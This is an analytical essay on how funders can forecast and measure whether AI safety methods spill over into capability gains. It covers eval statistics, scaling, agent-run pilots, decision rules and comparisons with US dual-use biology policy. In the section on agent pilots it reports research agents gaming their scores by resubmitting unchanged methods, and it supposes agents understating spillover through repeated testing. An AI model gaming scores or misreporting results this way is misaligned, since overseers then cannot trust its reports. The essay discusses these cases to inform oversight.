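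A one-point gain on a general benchmark is easy to miss. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for working out how easy. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points. If the team tests two such models independently, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(1.45² + 1.45²), or about 2 points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so an observed gain of one point could reflect anything from a three-point loss to a five-point gain.

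The team can do better by giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question. Suppose the method turns 35 wrong answers into right ones and 25 right answers into wrong ones. The score rises by one point, and the models differ in correctness on 60 of the 1,000 questions, or 6%. If *d* is this share, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(*d* / *n*) = √(0.06 / 1,000) = 0.8 points.

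With 14,000 questions, about as many as in the widely used knowledge test MMLU, it falls to 0.2 points, so a one-point gain would be clearly visible.

But 6% is optimistic for many comparisons. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. At 70% accuracy, this means the models differ on about 21% of the questions.

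Much of that disagreement is luck, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Two copies of a model may therefore differ on many questions even if the safety method has done nothing. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this effect. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang calculates that a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. For multiple-choice questions, Miller suggests recording the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which eliminates this kind of luck.

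The team can also calculate in advance how many questions it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of *g*, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, Miller's formula comes to about

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *g*²

To detect a one-point difference between the models, the team needs about 4,700 questions if the models differ on 6% of them, and about 16,500 if they differ on 21%.

These figures assume that the questions are unrelated. In some reading tests, many questions are about the same passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage gets several of them wrong. On one such test, Miller found that the true standard error was three times what the simple formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

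Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs, which comes from chance differences such as the order of the data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained many small language models from scratch, repeating the largest runs three times. For some training datasets, the standard deviation between repeated runs was as high as 2 points on most tests.

Let *q* be the standard error due to the questions, *r* the standard deviation between training runs, and *k* the number of runs with the method and also the number without it. Then the standard error of the difference is

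√(*q*² + 2*r*² / *k*)

The table shows what an observed gain of one point means in different pilots, for models with about 70% accuracy. In the last two rows, *r* is assumed to be one point.

| Test | Standard error | 95% range for the true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two models tested independently on 1,000 questions each | 2.0 points | −3.0 to 5.0 |
| Same 1,000 questions, models differ on 21% | 1.4 points | −1.8 to 3.8 |
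| Same 1,000 questions, models differ on 6% | 0.8 points | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| Same 14,000 questions, models differ on 6% | 0.2 points | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| As above, allowing for variation between single training runs | 1.4 points | −1.8 to 3.8 |
| As above, with ten training runs of each version | 0.5 points | 0.0 to 2.0 |

The fourth row shows only whether one particular trained copy is better than another. A forecaster wants to know whether the method tends to make models better, which the last two rows address. If *r* were 2 points, getting a standard error of half a point would take almost 40 runs of each version. Safety methods usually start from an already trained model, so their results may vary less than those in *DataDecide*. The team can check this by training a few copies without the method and comparing them.

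### From small models to large ones

Training a leading model 20 times to measure a side effect is too expensive, so a pilot has to use a small model. The result may not hold for larger models.

RLHF is the best-known example of how measuring a small version can mislead. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared models of several sizes before and after RLHF, using their average scores on seven tests of knowledge and language. When the questions came without worked examples, RLHF lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples, the two larger models scored about the same as before. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already had extra training on code.

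Bai and colleagues found that RLHF reduced general capabilities in their smallest models but improved them in larger ones. They think this is partly because larger models lose less of what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new. A reviewer who saw only a pilot on the smallest models might have forecast that the method would not advance capabilities. Bai and colleagues warned in a footnote that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

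It is hard to say how often small models mislead in this way. The most thorough test compared training datasets rather than safety methods. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at one billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters, which took about 2% of the compute, correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80% of pairs.

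A pilot of a safety method would probably do worse than 80%. Some of the datasets differ a lot in quality, but many safety methods may hardly change general scores, and small differences are the easiest to get wrong. A model with one billion parameters is also tiny by today's standards.

The choice of benchmark also matters a great deal. Scores on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, identified the better dataset with about 100,000 times less compute than the full-sized models needed. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, were almost no use until the models were at full size. On two coding tests, the small models solved too few problems for a comparison. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability the models assigned to correct solutions, the results identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. The same change didn't help small models predict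 accuracy on two mathematics tests, so a pilot on a very small model could miss spillover into mathematics entirely.

Small pilots can also mislead because some methods help more at larger scale. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was worth a 77-fold increase in compute at the scale of 2017. Most of the changes they studied seem to help models of all sizes about equally, but they estimate that two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023, counting each doubling equally. If safety methods are similar, pilots will give accurate results for most of them but misleading results for the few with the largest effects. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method could make small models worse and large ones better.

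A team can look for such a trend by running the pilot at several sizes. Suppose the gain is 0.2 points at 100 million parameters, 0.6 at one billion and 1.0 at ten billion, each with a standard error of 0.5. A straight line through these results rises by 0.4 points with each tenfold increase in size, so it predicts a gain of 1.8 points at a trillion parameters. But the 95% range for that prediction runs from about −0.4 to 4 points, even if the true trend is a straight line.

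It may be better to spend the money on one larger pilot than on pilots of several sizes. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, and none chose datasets better than simply ranking them at one size with the same amount of compute. The exception would be a method that reduces capabilities in small models. Given the experience with RLHF, a reviewer should see results at a second size before treating that reduction as reassuring.

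### Pilots run by AI agents

AI agents have made experiments like these much cheaper. Chen and colleagues asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it and used the score to choose its next attempt. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one H200 AI chip. The best methods also worked on safety tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

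An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. The $4 doesn't include the cost of training the models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an earlier project in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. According to Anthropic, 800 hours of the agents' work cost about $18,000 including training, or $22 an hour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents another agent, which corrects safety failures with little human help.

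At 30 minutes per run, training ten copies with a method and ten without it would take ten hours on one chip. Testing a random sample of 50 funded projects this way would take 500 hours, if their methods suit such short training. The results could show whether people or language models can forecast spillover.

Chen and colleagues measured general capabilities only so they could reject methods that seriously damaged them. They used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 200 tasks from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions. They rejected a method if the 95% range for the trained model's score on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's range.

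They report that this check can miss losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points. MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten methods they selected, and mathematics scores did so for seven. IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but never by enough to fail the check.

All ten IFEval scores fell, so Anthropic went further than the evidence when it wrote in its summary of the study that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall in about one in 1,000 studies. The ten results aren't fully independent, because they share the same tasks and some of the same starting models, but the decline is probably real.

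A better analysis might have detected losses without more training. The check compares a separate range for each model, although both models did the same tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, a task-by-task comparison of two models with about 70% accuracy on 200 tasks could detect a difference of about 6 points. The five largest falls would then have counted as losses.

The bigger problem for forecasting spillover is that the check never flags a gain. A method that raised the mathematics score by eight points would pass, just like one that left it unchanged. The three tests also did not include coding, so a gain there would have gone unnoticed. A funder who wants to use agents for spillover pilots would need to add larger tests and look for both gains and losses.

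Agents also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. An agent could also understate spillover by repeating the general tests until the gain disappeared. The funder can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and requiring a report on all of them. Chen and colleagues already had each agent write a description of its method that it couldn't change after seeing the result.

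Honest agents can make mistakes too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, especially in tasks without a clear standard of success. Agents could make such errors when deciding which benchmarks would reveal spillover into capabilities, though they are fairly unlikely to make them when measuring the scores.

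### What a capabilities team could do with the method

A pilot measures how a method performs when used by the researchers who developed it. They choose its settings to improve safety and may stop once the safety metric looks good. A capabilities team would try many variants, keep whichever raised general scores most, and perhaps drop the part that made the model safer.

The agents' results suggest that a single attempt at a method can greatly understate what a long search would achieve. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods. The researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven kinds of bad behaviour that the researchers worked on. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85%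 of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers. Part of the agents' lead is luck, since their result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

A pilot could miss a method's effect on capabilities because it used the wrong settings. For example, Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found only a very small gap between SGD, a simple optimizer, and the popular Adam for training transformers once SGD had the right settings. Researchers had long believed that SGD was much worse.

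A funder could get a measurement closer to the worst case by giving a second team a fixed budget to tune the method for general capabilities. But this would be capabilities research, and if it succeeded, it would produce the recipe the funder was worried about.

Even an ordinary pilot produces some of this knowledge. People may only suspect that a method helps with coding until a team runs the pilot and learns that it does, by how much and with which settings. Someone who hears only that "it adds three points on coding" learns that the method is worth trying.

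Who runs the pilot therefore matters. An independent institute usually has to work with small open models, so its results may not hold for leading models. A company can test its own models. In a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 ways to make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 safer. The best attempt scored 65% on a safety audit, close to the 72% scored by the model Anthropic released. A pilot like this leaves much less doubt about whether the results hold for leading models, but if it also reveals a gain in capabilities, the company can use that gain in its next model.

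The code for all three agent projects is public. This lets others check and build on the work, but people could probably also adapt much of the software to search for higher scores in mathematics or coding.

A funder can limit what a pilot reveals by having one outsider run the general benchmarks and tell the safety team only whether the gain passed the agreed threshold. The team can then continue its work without learning which settings make models more capable. But it also can't check the outsider's measurements or learn much from them.

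If the funder publishes only the pilots that found no spillover, later forecasters will underestimate how much spillover safety research causes. It could instead publish a total for all its pilots, such as "six of 50 methods raised general scores by at least a point", without naming the six.

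## Combining the forecasts and deciding what to start or share

A funder who has looked up past cases, applied the structural rules and paid for a pilot has three forecasts of the same event, and they probably disagree. The funder can combine them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Whether the combined probability is low enough to go ahead depends on how much good the project could do and how much harm spillover would cause.

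### From three forecasts to one

The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the chance of spillover divided by the chance of no spillover. Each new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among projects that cause spillover than among projects that don't. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reference class gives a proposal a 20% chance of spillover. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A reviewer then notices that the method improves something developers already optimize, which is a structural warning. If 60% of projects that cause spillover have this warning and 20% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds triple to 0.75, a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

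Next, suppose a pilot shows no gain in general capabilities. Some projects that cause spillover would also show no gain in a pilot, because some gains appear only in larger models or with different settings. If 27% of projects that cause spillover show no gain, compared with 90% of harmless projects, the likelihood ratio is 0.3.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance of spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
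| Reference class | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Structural warning | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Pilot without a gain | 0.3 | 0.225 | 18% |

The pilot result lowers the chance of spillover slightly more than the warning raised it. A better pilot that only 9% of spillover projects could pass would have lowered the chance to 7%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such ratios for AI safety projects. Until somebody does, a funder should try several ratios. If the warning's true ratio is between 1.5 and 6, the final forecast would be between 10% and 31%.

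### Counting the same case twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds new information to the evidence before it. Suppose the funder also asks a panel of experts, and the panel is worried about the proposal. Past panels worried about 60% of projects that caused spillover and 20% of the others, so this ratio is also 3. Before the pilot, the odds would be 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, or a 69% chance of spillover.

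But the experts may be worried because the proposal reminds them of RLHF, the best-known example behind the structural rule. If they have only applied the rule again, their worry adds no new evidence and the forecast should stay at 43%. To find the right ratio, the funder has to look only at projects that have the structural warning. If experts worry about 80% of those that cause spillover and 60% of those that don't, the ratio is 1.33 and the forecast rises to 50%.

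RLHF can distort the other numbers too. It may be one of the cases behind the 20%. The structural rule will also fit RLHF when tested on famous cases, because people had RLHF in mind when they wrote the rule. The ratio of 3 should therefore be estimated from projects other than RLHF. The pilot is less affected because it measures the new method itself.

A funder without such records can avoid the multiplication by showing the experts the reference class and the structural warning before they forecast, then using their final probability in place of both forecasts.

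### A simple decision rule

Let *B* be the expected safety benefit of a project after subtracting its cost, *p* the chance of spillover, and *H* the average harm if spillover occurs, in the same units as *B*. Declining the project is worth 0. Going ahead is worth *B* − *pH* on average, so the funder should go ahead if

*B* > *p* × *H*

or, equivalently, if *p* is below *B*/*H*. With a benefit of 10 points and a harm of 40, the threshold is 25%. The funder should decline the project at 43%, where the expected harm is 17 points, and accept it at 18%, where the expected harm is 7.

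The harm estimate has to include rare, very large cases. Suppose nine out of ten spillovers do 20 points of harm and the tenth does 220. The average is 40. A funder who overlooked the tenth would estimate the harm at 20, set the threshold at 50% and approve the project even with a 43% chance of spillover.

By this rule, a low chance of success is a poor defence of a risky project, though people sometimes offer it as one. If the chance of success falls by half, the expected benefit and the chance of spillover both fall by about half, so a bad project is still bad but matters less.

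Two people who agree on *p* can still reach opposite decisions if they assign different values to *H*. For a company that welcomes more capable models, *H* may be negative, and the rule then favours every useful project. If people write down both numbers, they can at least see whether they disagree about the forecast or the harm.

### When a pilot is worth its price

A pilot is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. In the example, the chance of spillover before the pilot is 43%. The pilot will find no gain with a probability of

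0.43 × 0.27 + 0.57 × 0.9 = 0.63

and the chance of spillover then falls to 18%. Otherwise the pilot finds a gain, and the chance rises to 85%.

If the benefit is 10 points, the funder would decline the project if there were no pilot, and get 0. After a pilot, the funder goes ahead 63% of the time, and the project then has an expected value of 10 − 0.184 × 40, or 2.64 points. The pilot is therefore worth up to 0.63 × 2.64, or about 1.7 points. The table repeats this calculation for other benefits, with the harm still at 40 points.

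| Expected benefit | Decision without a pilot | Decision with a pilot | Most the pilot is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Decline | Decline whatever it finds | 0 |
| 10 | Decline | Go ahead if it finds no gain | 1.7 |
| 20 | Go ahead | Go ahead if it finds no gain | 5.1 |
| 35 | Go ahead | Go ahead whatever it finds | 0 |

A pilot is most useful when the benefit and the expected harm are close, which is also when people argue longest. Any estimate of the pilot's harms should include the risk that someone learns from it how to make models more capable.

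### Starting, sharing and publishing

The 18% figure applies if the team does the research, shares it and publishes it. Each of these steps adds some benefit and some risk, and a funder should judge them separately. The last column of the next table is for the case where the funder can run a further test before each step. The test would find a gain for 80% of the methods that would cause spillover at that step, and for 10% of the others.

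| Step | Added benefit | Added chance of spillover | Expected value | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, and keep the results inside | 3 | 4% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Share with one partner | 4 | 5% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Publish | 3 | 9% | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| All three | 10 | 18% | 2.8 | |

A funder who decides on the whole project at once will approve it, because it is worth 2.8, which is positive. But stopping before publication would be worth more, at 3.4.

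The same test is worth about twice as much before publication as before the start of a project. The funder also needs a perfect answer less at the start, because it can stop the project three months later. Sharing a method with a partner can't be undone, but the partner may be willing to keep it private. The case for waiting is strongest before publication, which is irreversible.

In practice, the decision to start a project is hard to keep separate from the decision to publish it. Researchers need publications for their careers, and a team that has worked on something for two years will want to publish it. The grant agreement should therefore say that publication is a separate decision.

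### Forecasting dangerous biology

American officials have dealt for years with a similar problem in research on viruses and bacteria. Making a virus more contagious in a laboratory may show which natural mutations to watch for, but the new virus could escape, or someone could use the method to cause harm.

In one of the best-known cases, Australian researchers looking for a way to limit mouse populations reported in 2001 that they had added a gene for IL-4, a protein that regulates the immune system, to the mousepox virus. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the gene unexpectedly suppressed the immune response that normally fights the virus, and all ten mice in the experimental group died. More than 60% of the mice already vaccinated against mousepox also died.

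Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the same change might help smallpox get past its vaccine. Someone reading the proposal would have had little reason to expect this. Once the results existed, the main remaining question was whether to publish them. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise add such a gene to a contagious virus without considering what it could create.

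US policy nevertheless relied on foresight. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced an extra review for proposals that its funding agencies "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are germs that could cause a pandemic and that researchers have made more contagious or more harmful. The same phrase appeared in wider rules on "dual use" research, which is useful research that people could also misuse. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) had already argued that the idea of dual use did not clearly show which research needed more scrutiny.

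In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the 2017 standard because HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that some people might read it as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". Officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) thought the criteria were clear, but the NIH institute most involved in this research had written its own guidance, which advised staff to refer doubtful cases.

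From 2017 to September 2022, HHS reviewed only three proposals, all from that institute. Two were bird flu projects first funded in 2013, and both went ahead. NIH funded the third after the applicants switched to methods that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. The reviewers could only give advice. HHS didn't publish their names or qualifications, which officials said was to protect them because staff had faced threats. By December 2025, HHS still hadn't adopted a standard for the phrase, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

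The decision rule also implies that no phrase about likelihood can work for every experiment, because the right threshold depends on the harm and the benefit. "More likely than not" sets a threshold of 50%, and "certain" sets one close to 100%. But if an escaped virus would do a thousand times as much harm as the experiment would do good, the threshold for funding should be 0.1%, and the threshold for a closer look should be even lower. The benefit is also disputed. GAO found broad agreement that such research can be risky, but no such agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines and treatments.

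### The policy of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, the US government replaced these rules with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or a vaccine less effective. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, if the result could seriously harm society. If such an outcome is only possible, an independent body reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days.

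The definitions come closer to a probability than the old phrase did. An experiment has "the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes they think are possible but highly unlikely. However, the policy doesn't give a number for "non-trivial likelihood" or "substantial risk".

It also covers unexpected results, like those of the mousepox experiment. Researchers who find that their work may fall under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize and report it, they can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects raise no such concern.

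Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. A funding suspension that began in 2025 continues until the guidance and the new reviews are in place. It covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of risky research, says in the article that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology considers the banned categories too broad and fears that the ban will weaken the response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP reports in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

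### Where the comparison with AI fails

In biology, a pilot can be as dangerous as the full project, because making even a little of a more contagious virus to test a method means the virus now exists. An AI team can train two small models and compare their coding scores with far less risk. AI funders can therefore rely more on measurement and less on forecasting than biology funders can.

The harm also comes about differently, because a virus can escape even if nobody wants to use it, whereas spillover usually requires a developer to adopt a method. A forecaster in AI therefore has to predict that choice as well as the result of the experiment. A list of banned outcomes would make little sense, because the outcome is better reasoning or coding, which companies openly work on. Banning any safety project with a "substantial risk" of such a gain would stop a lot of useful research, while companies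 looked for the same gain elsewhere.

Even the new biology policy mostly exempts purely computational research, and code and models are the main products of most AI safety projects. Files are also harder to destroy than virus samples, because a laboratory can rarely be sure that it has deleted every copy. The policy also has limited power over research without federal money, and it only strongly encourages institutions that receive no such money to follow it.

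AI forecasters could at least learn faster than HHS reviewers. HHS reviewed three proposals in about five years, too few to show whether anyone's forecasts were good. If one in ten AI safety projects also advances capabilities, a funder with 100 projects would have about ten cases to learn from.

Some of the biology rules would still be useful in AI. A duty to report unexpected gains would help when a method has effects its inventors didn't foresee. Random audits would show how often forecasts of "no spillover" are wrong, which funders otherwise seldom find out. The third flu proposal shows that reviewers can ask for a different method instead of just approving or rejecting a proposal.

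### When the partner is a rival

Two states can agree on a forecast and still disagree about whether a joint project is worthwhile. Suppose both think the project has a 15% chance of spillover and would bring each of them 6 points of safety benefit. The leading state would lose 60 points from spillover, because it would face more dangerous AI and also lose part of its lead. The other state would lose 10.

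| | Leading country | Country behind |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 6 | 6 |
| Expected harm | 0.15 × 60 = 9 | 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 |
| Value of the project | −3 | 4.5 |
| Highest acceptable chance of spillover | 10% | 60% |

Both sides therefore have a reason to misstate their forecasts, and averaging the numbers won't reliably correct this. The leading country can also refuse more easily by giving a high forecast than by admitting that it wants to protect its lead.

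The two countries could instead keep their forecasts private. Each would compare its forecast with its own threshold and announce only "yes" or "no". Since either side can refuse, neither has to trust the other's forecast. But if the leading country shares nine methods and refuses to share a tenth, its rival learns that the tenth is probably worth copying. The leading country could hide this by agreeing on whole categories of research in advance, or by refusing a few harmless methods at random.

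The two countries may also be able to make a deal. The country behind gains 4.5 points and the leading country loses 3. If the country behind allowed inspections of its data centres, and lost 2 points by doing so while the leading country gained 4, both would gain overall.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that the usual checks on research with foreign partners seldom cover the details of a particular technology. Researchers may have to check a partner's name against sanctions lists, for example, or look for military links. The US biology policy is even simpler for some partners. It bans federal funding for any life sciences research in a "country of concern", which includes China, according to 虎嗅网. This rule doesn't require a forecast, so there is none to manipulate. But a similar rule for AI would also block federally funded work with China on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues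 consider one of the best areas for rivals to share.

A joint panel can be more useful for deciding how to measure spillover than for estimating its probability. Its members could choose an open model that both countries already have, agree on benchmarks, and let each country run the same comparison separately. If the results match, neither side has to trust the other's forecast or reveal anything about its best models. Rivals have worked together on measurement before. The United States and the Soviet Union developed ways to verify nuclear agreements in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues say helped arms control.

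However, both countries have to know the method before they can test it. They could start with methods that seem unlikely to cause spillover, and leave the riskier ones until they have compared some forecasts with results.

### Releasing results in stages

Hobbhahn and Chan suggest "differential publishing", a compromise between secrecy and publication. A team first sends a risky finding to a few trusted people in a private document. Later it might post the finding on a forum where many readers care about AI safety, then put it on a public preprint server, and finally submit it to a conference. Findings with little use for capabilities can go straight to a wide audience.

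Sharing a finding privately works best when only a few specialists can use it to make AI safer. Hobbhahn and Chan think most of the direct benefit of a project comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems. If they are right, sharing only with that community would preserve much of the benefit at a lower risk. Private sharing is less suitable for software tools, which improve when many people use them and report and fix faults. It also excludes newcomers, and authors get less criticism and credit.

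Secrets become harder to keep as the circle grows. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of passing the idea on, independently of the others. With *n* members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

or 18% for 20 people, 40% for 50 and 87% for 200. Members who work for an AI company could also use the idea there without telling anyone. Staged release therefore mostly buys time, which is worth most when no other group is close to the same idea.

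The team also needs to gather evidence during the delay, or it will face the same decision afterward with nothing new to go on. For example, it could hold a method back for three months while two trusted outsiders spend 100 hours trying to raise general capability scores with it, then publish if they fail.

### Reviews after the results

Partners can agree at the start to meet again once there are results. They can then replace some of the forecast with a measurement, but their options depend on what they have already shared.

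| Time of the review | What the partners can still change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| After a pilot | Whether to continue, and with which method | What the team has learned |
| After the project, before sharing | Who gets the results, and whether they also get the code and settings | What team members remember if they move to another employer |
| After sharing with one partner | Further sharing, later versions, and access to joint data or computers | What the partner already knows |
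| After publication | Funding for follow-up work, and the release of improved versions | Other people's access to the method |

A review after publication can still be useful if the published version is weak, because the funder can decide not to pay for improving it. The review also shows how accurate the original forecast was.

Before the work begins, the partners should agree on a date, a measurement and what will follow from the result, because later the researchers will want to publish and the partner will want the code. For example, they could agree that if the method raises the average general score by two points or more, the code will stay with the two institutes for a year.

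Rival countries also need to settle what happens if they can't agree on the measurement. If the default is publication, the country that is behind can get the code released by disputing every result, and if the default is secrecy, the leading country can keep the code private the same way. They could let an outside laboratory run the deciding test, but they would have to choose it at the beginning, before either knows which result it will want.
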